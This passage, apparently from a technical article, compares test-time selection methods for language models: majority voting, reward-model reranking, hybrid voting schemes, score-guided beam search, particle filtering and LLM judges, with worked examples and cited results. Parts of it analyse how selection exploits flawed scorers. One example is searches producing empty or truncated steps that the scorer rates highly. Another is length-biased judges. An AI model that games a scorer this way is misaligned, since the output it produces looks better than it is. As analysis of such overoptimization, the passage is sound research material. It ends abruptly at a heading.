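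Readers can also assume that formal code covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

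The Riemann proof avoids this problem because its formal statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.

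## Majority voting compared with reward-model reranking

Many questions that proof checkers and test suites can't check still have a short final answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, so a system can compare sampled answers with each other without scoring any of them. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that does this, called *self-consistency* or majority voting. The system samples several step-by-step solutions from the model and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

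In one published example, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B answered 40 when it chose the most likely word at each step, because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Majority voting works if correct solutions tend to end at the same number while incorrect ones end at different numbers.

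With 40 samples, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came within the first 5 or 10 samples. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave its solutions about equal probabilities.

### What more votes converge on

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability under the reference model. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable final answer, whether or not that answer is right.

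Take two problems. On the first, the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. On the second, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and three wrong ones 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the system breaks ties at random, the vote is right this often:

| Samples | Correct 40%, leading error 25% | Correct 30%, leading error 40% | Average of the two |
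|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| 100 | 97% | 11% | 54% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 50% |

The average falls after 100 samples even though majority voting has no scorer whose errors could be exploited. The first problem's vote settles sooner because the gap between its two leading answers is larger. After that, extra samples only make the correct answer less likely to win by chance on the second problem. Experiments have also found such declines, but *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) describes them as exceptions to a general pattern of improvement.

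Majority voting needs many samples when the correct answer is only slightly more likely than the most common wrong answer. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples grows like 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two probabilities, so halving Δ quadruples the samples needed. Best-of-n needs only about 1/Δ samples if its scorer always ranks the correct answer first. On the first problem, six draws give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, which such a scorer would then select.

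Majority voting doesn't select for extreme scores, so an answer that the model gives once in 1,000 tries will almost never win, however highly a scorer might rate it. If we count only final answers, the KL divergence between the vote and the model levels off at log(1/p), where p is the probability of the most common answer. That is 0.92 nats for both problems, although the vote is right on one and wrong on the other. Komiyama and colleagues fairly call majority voting robust to reward hacking, but it doesn't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

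### When a reward model rescues the answer and when it spoils it

Reward-model reranking is best-of-n with a reward model as the scorer. Suppose a scorer's scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct solutions and mean 0 for wrong ones. In one version, the wrong solutions' scores also have a standard deviation of 1. In the other, it is 1.5, so a few wrong solutions get very high scores.

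| Method, with 100 samples | Correct 40%, leading error 25% | Correct 30%, leading error 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97% | 11% |
| Best-of-100, wrong scores with spread 1 | 90% | 84% |
| Best-of-100, wrong scores with spread 1.5 | 36% | 26% |

With the smaller-spread scorer, best-of-n does better than voting on the second problem because it doesn't require the correct answer to be common. It does 7 points worse on the first problem, where voting was already nearly perfect. With the larger-spread scorer, best-of-100 is less accurate than a single random answer on both problems.

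Reranking beats voting when the model's most common answer is wrong and the highest scores go mostly to correct solutions. It does worse than voting when the most common answer is right but the reward model gives a few wrong solutions far too high a score. An operator who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell from the votes which case applies.

### Three early comparisons

Before self-consistency was introduced, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that reranking too many solutions could reduce accuracy. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem from a GPT-3 model and trained a verifier to predict which ones had reached the right final answer. At test time, the system returned the solution that the verifier rated highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter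 model that answered once. The smaller model's accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall. The researchers suggested that the search was finding incorrect solutions that the verifier wrongly rated highly.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared majority voting with two reward models built on GPT-4 in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The outcome reward model was trained on final answers alone, and the process reward model on human labels for individual steps. Each model chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. With all 1,860 samples, the process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and its lead over voting widened as n grew. The outcome model was only slightly better than voting, and on the easiest fifth of the problems it got slightly worse with more samples.

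They also tried questions from recent exams, with 100 samples for each:

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The outcome model scored lower than voting on all three AP exams and much higher on the contests. This roughly fits the two worked problems, if the correct answer is usually the most common sampled answer on AP questions and often isn't on contest questions. The process model scored highest on every exam, so reranking with a good enough scorer need not reduce accuracy on the easy questions. With only 45 to 84 questions per exam, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

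In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to measure how much of the available improvement such methods miss. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They then selected answers by majority voting, with the reward model ArmoRM, and by voting weighted by ArmoRM's scores. The largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, about 57 percentage points below coverage at 10,000 samples.

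Voting leaves this gap because rare correct answers don't change which answer is most common. A reward model could still select them if their reasoning was recognizably sound. To check whether correct answers were just lucky guesses, the researchers read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions had valid reasoning, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. This suggests that better scorers could find more of the rare correct answers, although reviewers have found more faulty reasoning behind correct answers on harder problems.

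### Letting scores count as votes

Several hybrids are designed to keep the vote's protection against outlier scores while giving an uncommon correct answer a chance. One is *score-weighted voting*, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. With many samples, this total is proportional to the answer's probability times its average score. On the second problem above, the correct answer wins if its average score is more than 4/3 times that of the leading error. On the first, the leading error needs an average more than 1.6 times that of the correct answer to win. One overrated solution has little influence if the scores are bounded, because it barely changes the average.

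Weighted voting, which adds up the raw scores for each answer, can be less accurate than plain voting. In *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025), it scored 54.9% on a set of commonsense questions, compared with 76.2% for plain voting. Negative scores are one possible cause, since adding them up penalizes an answer for being common.

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) weights votes by a measure of the model's own confidence instead of a reward model's scores, and reports consistent gains over plain voting.

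Another approach, used by Cobbe and colleagues, is to rank solutions with a verifier and take a vote among only the highest-ranked ones. With 100 samples, voting worked best among the top 3 to 5. With 3,200, it worked best among about the top 30, which is a smaller share of the samples but enough to outvote several wrong solutions that the verifier had scored highly.

#### Best-of-Majority

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, reverse that order and count before they score. The system draws N solutions, groups them by final answer, and removes every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α. It then returns the highest-scoring answer among those left. (The full method can submit several answers; this is the version with one.)

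The guarantee rests on a short argument. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error over the reference model's answers, with all rewards between 0 and 1. An answer y with probability π(y) and error Δ(y) contributes π(y)Δ(y)² to that average, so

$$\pi(y)\,\Delta(y)^2 \le \varepsilon^2, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad |\Delta(y)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi(y)}}.$$

A scorer with a small average error can't be badly wrong about a common answer. In the second worked problem with ε = 0.1, the correct answer has probability 0.3, so it scores at least 0.82. The leading error has probability 0.4, so it scores at most 0.16, and reranking places the correct answer above it. But a wrong answer that the model gives once in 100 tries could have a perfect score without exceeding the limit on average error. Best-of-n with a large enough n would find and return that answer, whereas the frequency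 filter removes it before reranking.

Di and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the loss compared with a perfect answer is at most the scorer's error on the correct answer plus a constant times $\varepsilon/\sqrt{p}$, where p is the correct answer's probability. In the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The bound does not get worse as N grows, a guarantee that ordinary best-of-n lacks. Voting can fail even when the weights come from a perfect reward model. The ideal threshold for the filter is 3p/4, but p is unknown, and a threshold above p will usually remove the correct answer.

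In experiments with Best-of-Majority, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, generated 500 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model scored them. Majority voting solved 86.4% of the problems, best-of-500 solved 83.6%, and Best-of-Majority solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The best threshold beat voting by one percentage point, or five problems. On the 2024 AIME, a harder contest, best-of-n tended to get worse as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed roughly steady.

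The best-of-n baseline may have been weaker than usual because the researchers gave each final answer the average score of the solutions that reached it. Averaging lowers a common answer's score below that of its best solution but doesn't change the score of an answer that only one solution reached, so it favors the answers that the frequency filter removes.

#### Majority of the Bests

Rakhsha and colleagues observe that whether best-of-n returns the correct answer often depends on chance. For about 175 of 500 mathematics problems, best-of-64 returned the correct answer with a probability between 10% and 90%. If the correct answer is still the most likely result, repeating best-of-n many times and taking the most common result raises the chance of being correct from, say, 45% to near certainty.

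Fresh samples for every repetition would be too expensive, so the method reuses one pool:

1. Draw N solutions and score them all.
2. Pick m of them at random, with replacement, and note the final answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat the second step thousands of times, which needs no further calls to the language model.
4. Return the final answer that won most often.

With the solutions sorted from lowest to highest score, the one in position k wins a round with probability

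$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m.$$

The method is a weighted vote in which the weights depend only on rank. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top solution gets 8% of the vote and the top quarter together get 96%. This is close to Cobbe and colleagues' vote among the top-scored solutions, but with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. A single overrated solution can get at most m/N of the vote. If m were equal to N, the top solution would get 63% and the method would always agree with best-of-n.

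The second worked problem shows that the method can work even with a poor scorer. When the scores of wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, best-of-10 returns the correct answer 43% of the time and the leading error 33% of the time. The most common winner is therefore correct, although voting and best-of-100 both usually fail. This depends on the scorer treating all wrong answers alike, and the method would fail if the scorer tended to give the leading error higher scores than other wrong answers.

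Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the resampled distribution approaches the true distribution of best-of-m as N and m grow and m/N shrinks to zero. They suggest $m=\sqrt N$ or an automatic rule for choosing m. The theorem doesn't say that the commonest winner is correct, and if it is wrong, the method is wrong more reliably than best-of-n. Across 30 combinations of model, scorer and benchmark, it consistently beat best-of-n in 25. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and 128 samples:

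| Benchmark | Majority vote | Best-of-128 | Score-weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.4% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 65.6% | 66.1% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 52.5% | 49.0% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.2% | 77.7% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Majority of the Bests seems to improve more on best-of-n than on simpler hybrids. On MATH-500, with three models and two scorers, it beat best-of-n by 2.5 to 11.4 points, but beat score-weighted voting by at most 2.5 points and tied with it in one case. A hybrid can also add little when the scorer is better. Lightman and colleagues tried weighting votes by their process model's scores and saw no noticeable improvement.

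### Newer scorers and reasoning models

Many newer reward models write a critique of a solution before giving a verdict, and a system can average the verdicts from several critiques to get a steadier score. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) also describes scorers that run pairwise tournaments between candidates or write their own test cases. All of these methods use computation that could instead generate more samples for voting.

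Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with reranking using equal amounts of computation. Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, and a version trained to write critiques checked each solution up to 32 times. Reranking with critiques easily beat voting when both used the same number of solutions, and it needed only a quarter as many solutions to match voting. But a critique could be twice as long as a solution, so the researchers counted the computation for S solutions with V critiques each as S(1 + 2V). One solution with 32 critiques therefore takes as much computation as 65 unchecked solutions. By this measure, reranking needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

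Voting leveled off at around 128 solutions, and any further gain had to come from checking the solutions. The critiques helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. The overall pattern also held for larger models and for QwQ-32B, an early open reasoning model.

Komiyama and colleagues studied voting with 11 open reasoning models, drawing at least 80 answers to each problem. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was more accurate with 100 votes than with 10 on all four benchmarks they plotted. To save computation, they stop sampling a problem once the votes give strong enough statistical evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. Three matching answers in a row may be enough, while a close vote needs more samples.

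They also pooled votes from different models. With unlimited votes on the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-20B would reach 90.0% and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would reach 73.0%, while a weighted mixture of the two would reach 93.3%. The weaker model helps because it makes different mistakes. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the mixture gains only one problem over the better model, and weights fitted to so few questions might not suit others. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) studies this difficulty along with the error from using a finite number of votes.

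All of these experiments used open models with at most 70 billion parameters. On a fixed benchmark, a stronger reference model should make voting more attractive because its most likely answer is correct more often. But people tend to give stronger models harder problems, which may remove this advantage.

### Agreement is also a proxy

Voting works only when a program can tell which answers are the same. Two good essays are almost never identical, and even in mathematics the system has to recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. Votes also split when a question has several right answers. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) tested voting on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, often in more than one valid way. Voting was about as accurate as a single attempt.

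More varied sampling can uncover rare correct answers, which helps if a good scorer can pick them out. But *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that spreading the probability more widely can also make a correct answer lose its lead in a majority vote.

The deeper problem is that the samples all come from one model, so their errors can be correlated even though the draws are independent. If a question's wording misleads the model, it affects every sample in the same way. A hybrid method may not correct this, because the scorer can make the same mistake. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that reward models relied more on whether a solution's steps fit together than on the problem statement. Such a scorer might well give a high score to a coherent solution to a misread question.

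Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winner was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested using it as a measure of confidence. It is useful on average, but it measures how concentrated the model's answers are, and an operator can increase it by sampling less randomly without making any answer more accurate. Relying on agreement can also cause a system that stops sampling early to settle on a wrong answer. In the second worked problem, the first three samples all give the most common wrong answer 6.4% of the time and all give the correct answer 2.7% of the time, so three matching answers at the start are more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

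## Search guided by scores on partial answers

Reranking and majority voting are applied only to complete answers. Guided search scores partial answers and drops the low-scoring ones, which saves the tokens needed to finish them, but the scorer has to rate each argument without its remaining steps.

The simplest version is *blockwise best-of-k*, which *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced. The system draws k short continuations, called blocks, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats from there until the answer is complete. If one block is as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n.

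Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in four. About one sample in a million is then fully correct, so ordinary best-of-16 would succeed about 16 times in a million. Blockwise best-of-16 with a perfect scorer finds a correct continuation 99% of the time at each step, so it completes the solution 90% of the time, using roughly as many tokens as 16 full answers.

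### One round of beam search

Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of it in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the system samples 16 first steps, scores them, keeps the best four, and samples four next steps from each. It then has 16 candidates again and repeats the round, up to 40 times. A score-weighted vote picks among the finished answers.

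A smaller example, with invented scores, shows what can go wrong. A shop takes 25% off an $80 coat and then another 10% off the reduced price, so the final price is $54. The system keeps two of four candidates in each round.

| Round | Candidate | Sound? | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 25% of $80 is $20, so the price falls to $60 | Yes | 0.81 | Yes |
| 1 | B: Together the discounts come to 35% | No | 0.84 | Yes |
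| 1 | C: 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, so 67.5% of the price remains | Yes | 0.66 | No |
| 1 | D: 25% of $80 is $25 | No | 0.20 | No |
| 2 | A, then: 10% of $60 is $6, leaving $54 | Yes | 0.78 | No |
| 2 | A, then: 10% of $80 is $8, leaving $52 | No | 0.50 | No |
| 2 | B, then: 35% of $80 is $28, leaving $52 | No | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | B, then: the customer pays 65% of $80, or $52 | No | 0.83 | Yes |

Both surviving answers are $52. The scorer missed by only 0.05, but further sampling from the survivors cannot recover the pruned $54 answer. Independent sampling would have finished all four solutions, and a vote, a test or a better scorer could still have picked a correct one. Monte Carlo tree search can return to branches it left earlier, but it needs more computation.

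### How pressure accumulates

Stepwise selection moves the model much further than the number of candidates suggests. Write an answer y as blocks $b_1,\dots,b_m$. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(b_i \mid b_1,\dots,b_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_i \mid b_1,\dots,b_{i-1})}.$$

Each block is a small best-of-k, so by the single-step formula each term averages at most log k − (k−1)/k. The whole answer therefore has

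$$\mathrm{KL} \le m\left(\log k - \frac{k-1}{k}\right).$$

Beirami and colleagues prove this, using the expected number of blocks instead of m when answers vary in length. For k = 4 and m = 10, the limit is about 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need n near 1,600 for the same limit, while ten blocks with four candidates each use about as many tokens as four full answers.

This is an upper bound, and the real distance can be much smaller. If half of the ten blocks can continue in only one way, because the model is copying the question or finishing a routine calculation, selection has no effect there and the limit drops to 3.2 nats. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar tradeoff between reward and KL with an n ten times smaller, so its advantage is that it needs less computation.

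The protection against rare answers weakens even faster. Best-of-k multiplies an answer's probability by at most k, but blockwise selection can do this at every block, so the limit over m blocks is $k^m$, which is about a million for k = 4 and m = 10. Suppose a dangerous answer requires a choice with probability 1/4 at each of ten blocks, and the scorer always ranks that choice highest. Ordinary best-of-4 returns the answer at most four times in a million, while blockwise best-of-4 returns it 2.2% of the time. An operator who has found n = 4 safe for whole answers can't assume that four candidates per block are safe.

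### Correct steps and promising steps

Scores on partial answers can measure two things. A process reward model trained on step labels estimates whether the latest step is correct. A *value model* estimates the probability that the language model will reach a correct final answer from this point. "Let x be the price of the coat" is a correct step that makes almost no progress, so it should score high on correctness but perhaps only middling on value. The value also depends on which model continues the answer, because a strong model may be likely to succeed with a difficult but correct approach that a weak model has little chance of completing.

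Developers can train a value model without human labels by sampling many solutions to each training problem and labeling every partial solution by whether the finished answer was right. The term "process reward model" sometimes covers value models too. Snell and colleagues, for example, use it for a scorer they trained by running many continuations from each step. They had first tried human step labels written for GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-n easily exploited the resulting scorer when Google's PaLM 2 supplied the answers. They suspected this happened because the two models' solutions were too different.

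Search can also score partial answers by the language model's own confidence, which takes less compute than a trained process reward model. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At width 4, the search keeps four paths and generates four continuations of each.

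| Model | Change from no search to width 4, scored by own confidence | Change from no search to width 4, scored by process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

With the same models and the same search, whether search helped depended on the scorer. Dalal and colleagues also derive a largest useful number of candidates, $1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$, where Δ is the quality gap between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the scorer's noise. This formula deserves less weight than the measurements because it assumes exactly one correct candidate, however many the system draws. It also marks the point where the best wrong candidate's expected score overtakes the correct one's, and search is not yet harmful at that point. When Δ = σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates, but among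 16 candidates the scorer still ranks the correct one first 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Snell and colleagues gave an early account of when search helps. They tested PaLM 2 on 500 competition problems from MATH with budgets of up to 256 answers. Beam search was well ahead of best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. They also sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with more computation, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better on the next two levels, and neither method made much progress on the hardest.

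Some solutions found by search seemed to exploit the scorer. They ended in repetitive, empty steps or had only one or two steps. Lookahead search, which judges each step by simulating a few more, generally did worst for the same amount of compute. The extra simulations used up some of that compute, so this may explain the poor results as much as overoptimization does. Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched best-of-64 with a budget of 16 samples, but the comparison didn't count the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

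Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a larger reversal. They fine-tuned the open models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH, and guided beam search with either a value model or a process reward model. They then compared the coverage of search and independent sampling at equal numbers of finished solutions. With the process reward model on GSM8K, search was more than 20 points ahead at one solution, behind at 16 solutions, and about 5 points behind at 32. With the value model on MATH, independent sampling overtook search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

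The table gives search's lead in coverage over repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, by MATH's own difficulty levels:

| Scorer and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
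| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

When Yu and colleagues left level 5 out of the training data, the value model's deficit there grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

Search did worst on hard problems here and on easy ones in Snell and colleagues' experiments, but the two results use different measures. Snell and colleagues checked the single answer the system returned, so best-of-n also suffered from the scorer's mistakes. The results here measure coverage, which credits repeated sampling with every correct solution, including those no scorer would pick. Both methods soon cover nearly all the easy problems, while each additional independent sample can still solve another hard one. Search's lower coverage matters most when a proof checker or good test suite can find the correct solution afterward. It would matter less to a user who gets one answer chosen by the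 same weak scorer.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues ran several completions from each partial solution and counted it as valid if any of them reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, the search generated at least one valid partial solution but at some step discarded all the valid ones it had. Generating more candidates while still keeping only eight did not help and sometimes lowered coverage, as the value model's scores increasingly led the search to discard better candidates.

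### Trusting the scores less

One remedy is to choose survivors partly at random. Yu and colleagues tried sampling them with probabilities that rose with the value model's scores. At the most random setting, the system kept a valid partial solution on MATH 6.1 percentage points more often than when it took the top scorers. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as the training labels do, the best candidate at that setting was at most about 10% more likely to survive than the worst. This nearly random selection may have done better partly because the top-scoring candidates resembled each other. These figures are for single selection steps, and gains in final accuracy could be smaller.

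A more targeted approach is to estimate where the scorer is unsure. In a follow-up, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, gave the value model a final layer of ten components that tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The system draws a random value for each candidate from that spread of opinions, keeps the highest, and repeats until it has enough survivors. These are the coverage figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K:

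| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Ordinary search | Uncertainty-aware search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, the method recovered most of the loss but only matched repeated sampling, and with one solution it lost almost 8 points. Search also generated eight candidates per step for every finished solution, so repeated sampling would compare even better if both used the same number of tokens. The paper describes the method as ineffective on MATH, where the value model was too weak. Song, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, also found process reward models unreliable on unfamiliar reasoning. They prove that the cumulative loss from bad choices grows linearly under standard search and can grow more slowly when the system accounts for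 uncertainty.

*Particle filtering* replaces pruning with resampling. The system extends N partial answers by one step, scores them, and draws N survivors with replacement, so a high-scoring partial answer may be copied several times and a low-scoring one may still survive. In round two of the coat example, four draws weighted by $e^{\text{score}}$ would keep the path to $54 about 70% of the time. They would also lose the top-scoring path 27% of the time, so resampling can discard a good partial answer by chance.

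Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* that this method solved 74.4% of the MATH-500 problems with Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 64. A variant of beam search that runs separate trees solved 65.7%, and best-of-n solved 58.6%. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the figures were 87.0%, 85.4% and 83.0%, respectively.

Resampling can still settle on a few partial answers too early. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* that process reward models scored early steps higher than their eventual success justified, and a few partial answers soon replaced the rest. Their version makes partial answers' chances of being kept more equal whenever variety drops during the first half of the search. With Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over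 budgets from 2 to 32, it solved 25.1% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 19.8% for plain particle filtering and 16.2% for beam search. On the 2024 exam it solved 21.0%, slightly below plain particle filtering's 21.6%. The method can correct for overconfidence, but not for a scorer that is consistently wrong.

Theory does not yet explain these gains well. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that particle filtering approaches the ideal distribution if no single step needs too large a boost and the scorer is close enough to the true value on average. Their error bound is

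$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(D+1)}{N}},$$

where H is the number of steps, C is the largest boost that a step needs, and D measures the scorer's error. For ten steps, C = 4 and a perfect scorer, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 40,000 partial answers. In their experiments, 32 were enough to beat best-of-32 on most MATH-500 problems. But a scorer that was closer to the true value by their measure didn't give higher accuracy, and often the reverse held.

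The system can also undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that seemingly harmless scoring errors can build up disastrously over a long answer, and that occasionally deleting the latest step prevents this for a broad class of errors. Golowich and colleagues point out that this method's running time grows at least with the square of the answer's length, and that the work can't run in parallel.

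Search does not always help a model already trained to reason at length. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B once the beam size exceeded 2, and leveled off or declined for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. In Giannone and colleagues' tests on the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off scored at best 38.9% with search. With reasoning on, it scored 35.5% without search and 41.1% with plain best-of-n.

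## Language models as judges and self-revision against a judge

Developers often use a language model to judge essays, advice and other open-ended answers. The gain from selecting answers this way depends partly on whether the model grades answers or compares them.

### Grades, comparisons and tournaments

Grading each answer separately takes only n calls to the judge, but it produces many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 grades and tied two-thirds of the pairs. Picking the answer with the top grade, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the gain of perfect selection over random choice. The judge had looked better on an ordinary check, in which its grades had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores across all answers.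 Much of that correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n compares, the correlation was 0.27.

Ties also limit selection pressure. If 30% of a model's answers get the top grade, that grade works like a pass-or-fail test, and drawing more answers soon stops helping or hurting.

Asking a judge which of two answers is better, instead of grading each one, breaks most ties. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that ties fell from 60% with grades to 4% with comparisons. Where the grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the comparisons were right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could distinguish many answers it had graded the same. But comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2 calls, or 2,016 for 64 answers. In a best-of-4 test that counted tokens, comparing all pairs did worse than grading.

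A knockout tournament among n answers needs only n − 1 comparisons, but one mistake by the judge can eliminate the best answer. If the judge picks the best answer over any other 80% of the time, that answer wins an eight-answer tournament (three rounds) 51% of the time and a 64-answer tournament (six rounds) 26% of the time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) describes a version in which several judges each assess a different aspect and decide every match by majority vote. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the best answer would win the eight-answer tournament 72% of the time.

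### A length bonus under selection

Random mistakes like these tend to cancel out over many judgments, but a consistent preference does not. Suppose the length of a model's answers is normally distributed, with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100. The quality of their content is unrelated to length and is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Readers like the usual length, so an answer 100 words longer or shorter loses 0.4 points of true reward. The loss grows with the square of the difference, so an answer 200 words off loses 1.6. One judge scores the content correctly but adds a point for every extra 100 words. Another ignores length but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The two judges' scores have the same correlation with content quality.

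| n | Average length chosen by the length-biased judge | True reward, length-biased judge | True reward, judge with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 words | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 10 | 409 words | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 477 words | 0.28 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 529 words | −0.03 | 1.89 |

With the length-biased judge, true reward peaks at around n = 20. Raising n makes the chosen answers longer, and each extra word lowers true reward by more while content improves more slowly. The judge with random errors also picks some answers by luck, but its errors don't favor longer answers. Averaging nine calls would cut those errors to a third, but it wouldn't reduce the length bonus, which is the same in every call. A judge that deducted a point per 100 words would do equally badly, by choosing answers that are too short.

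### What judges overvalue

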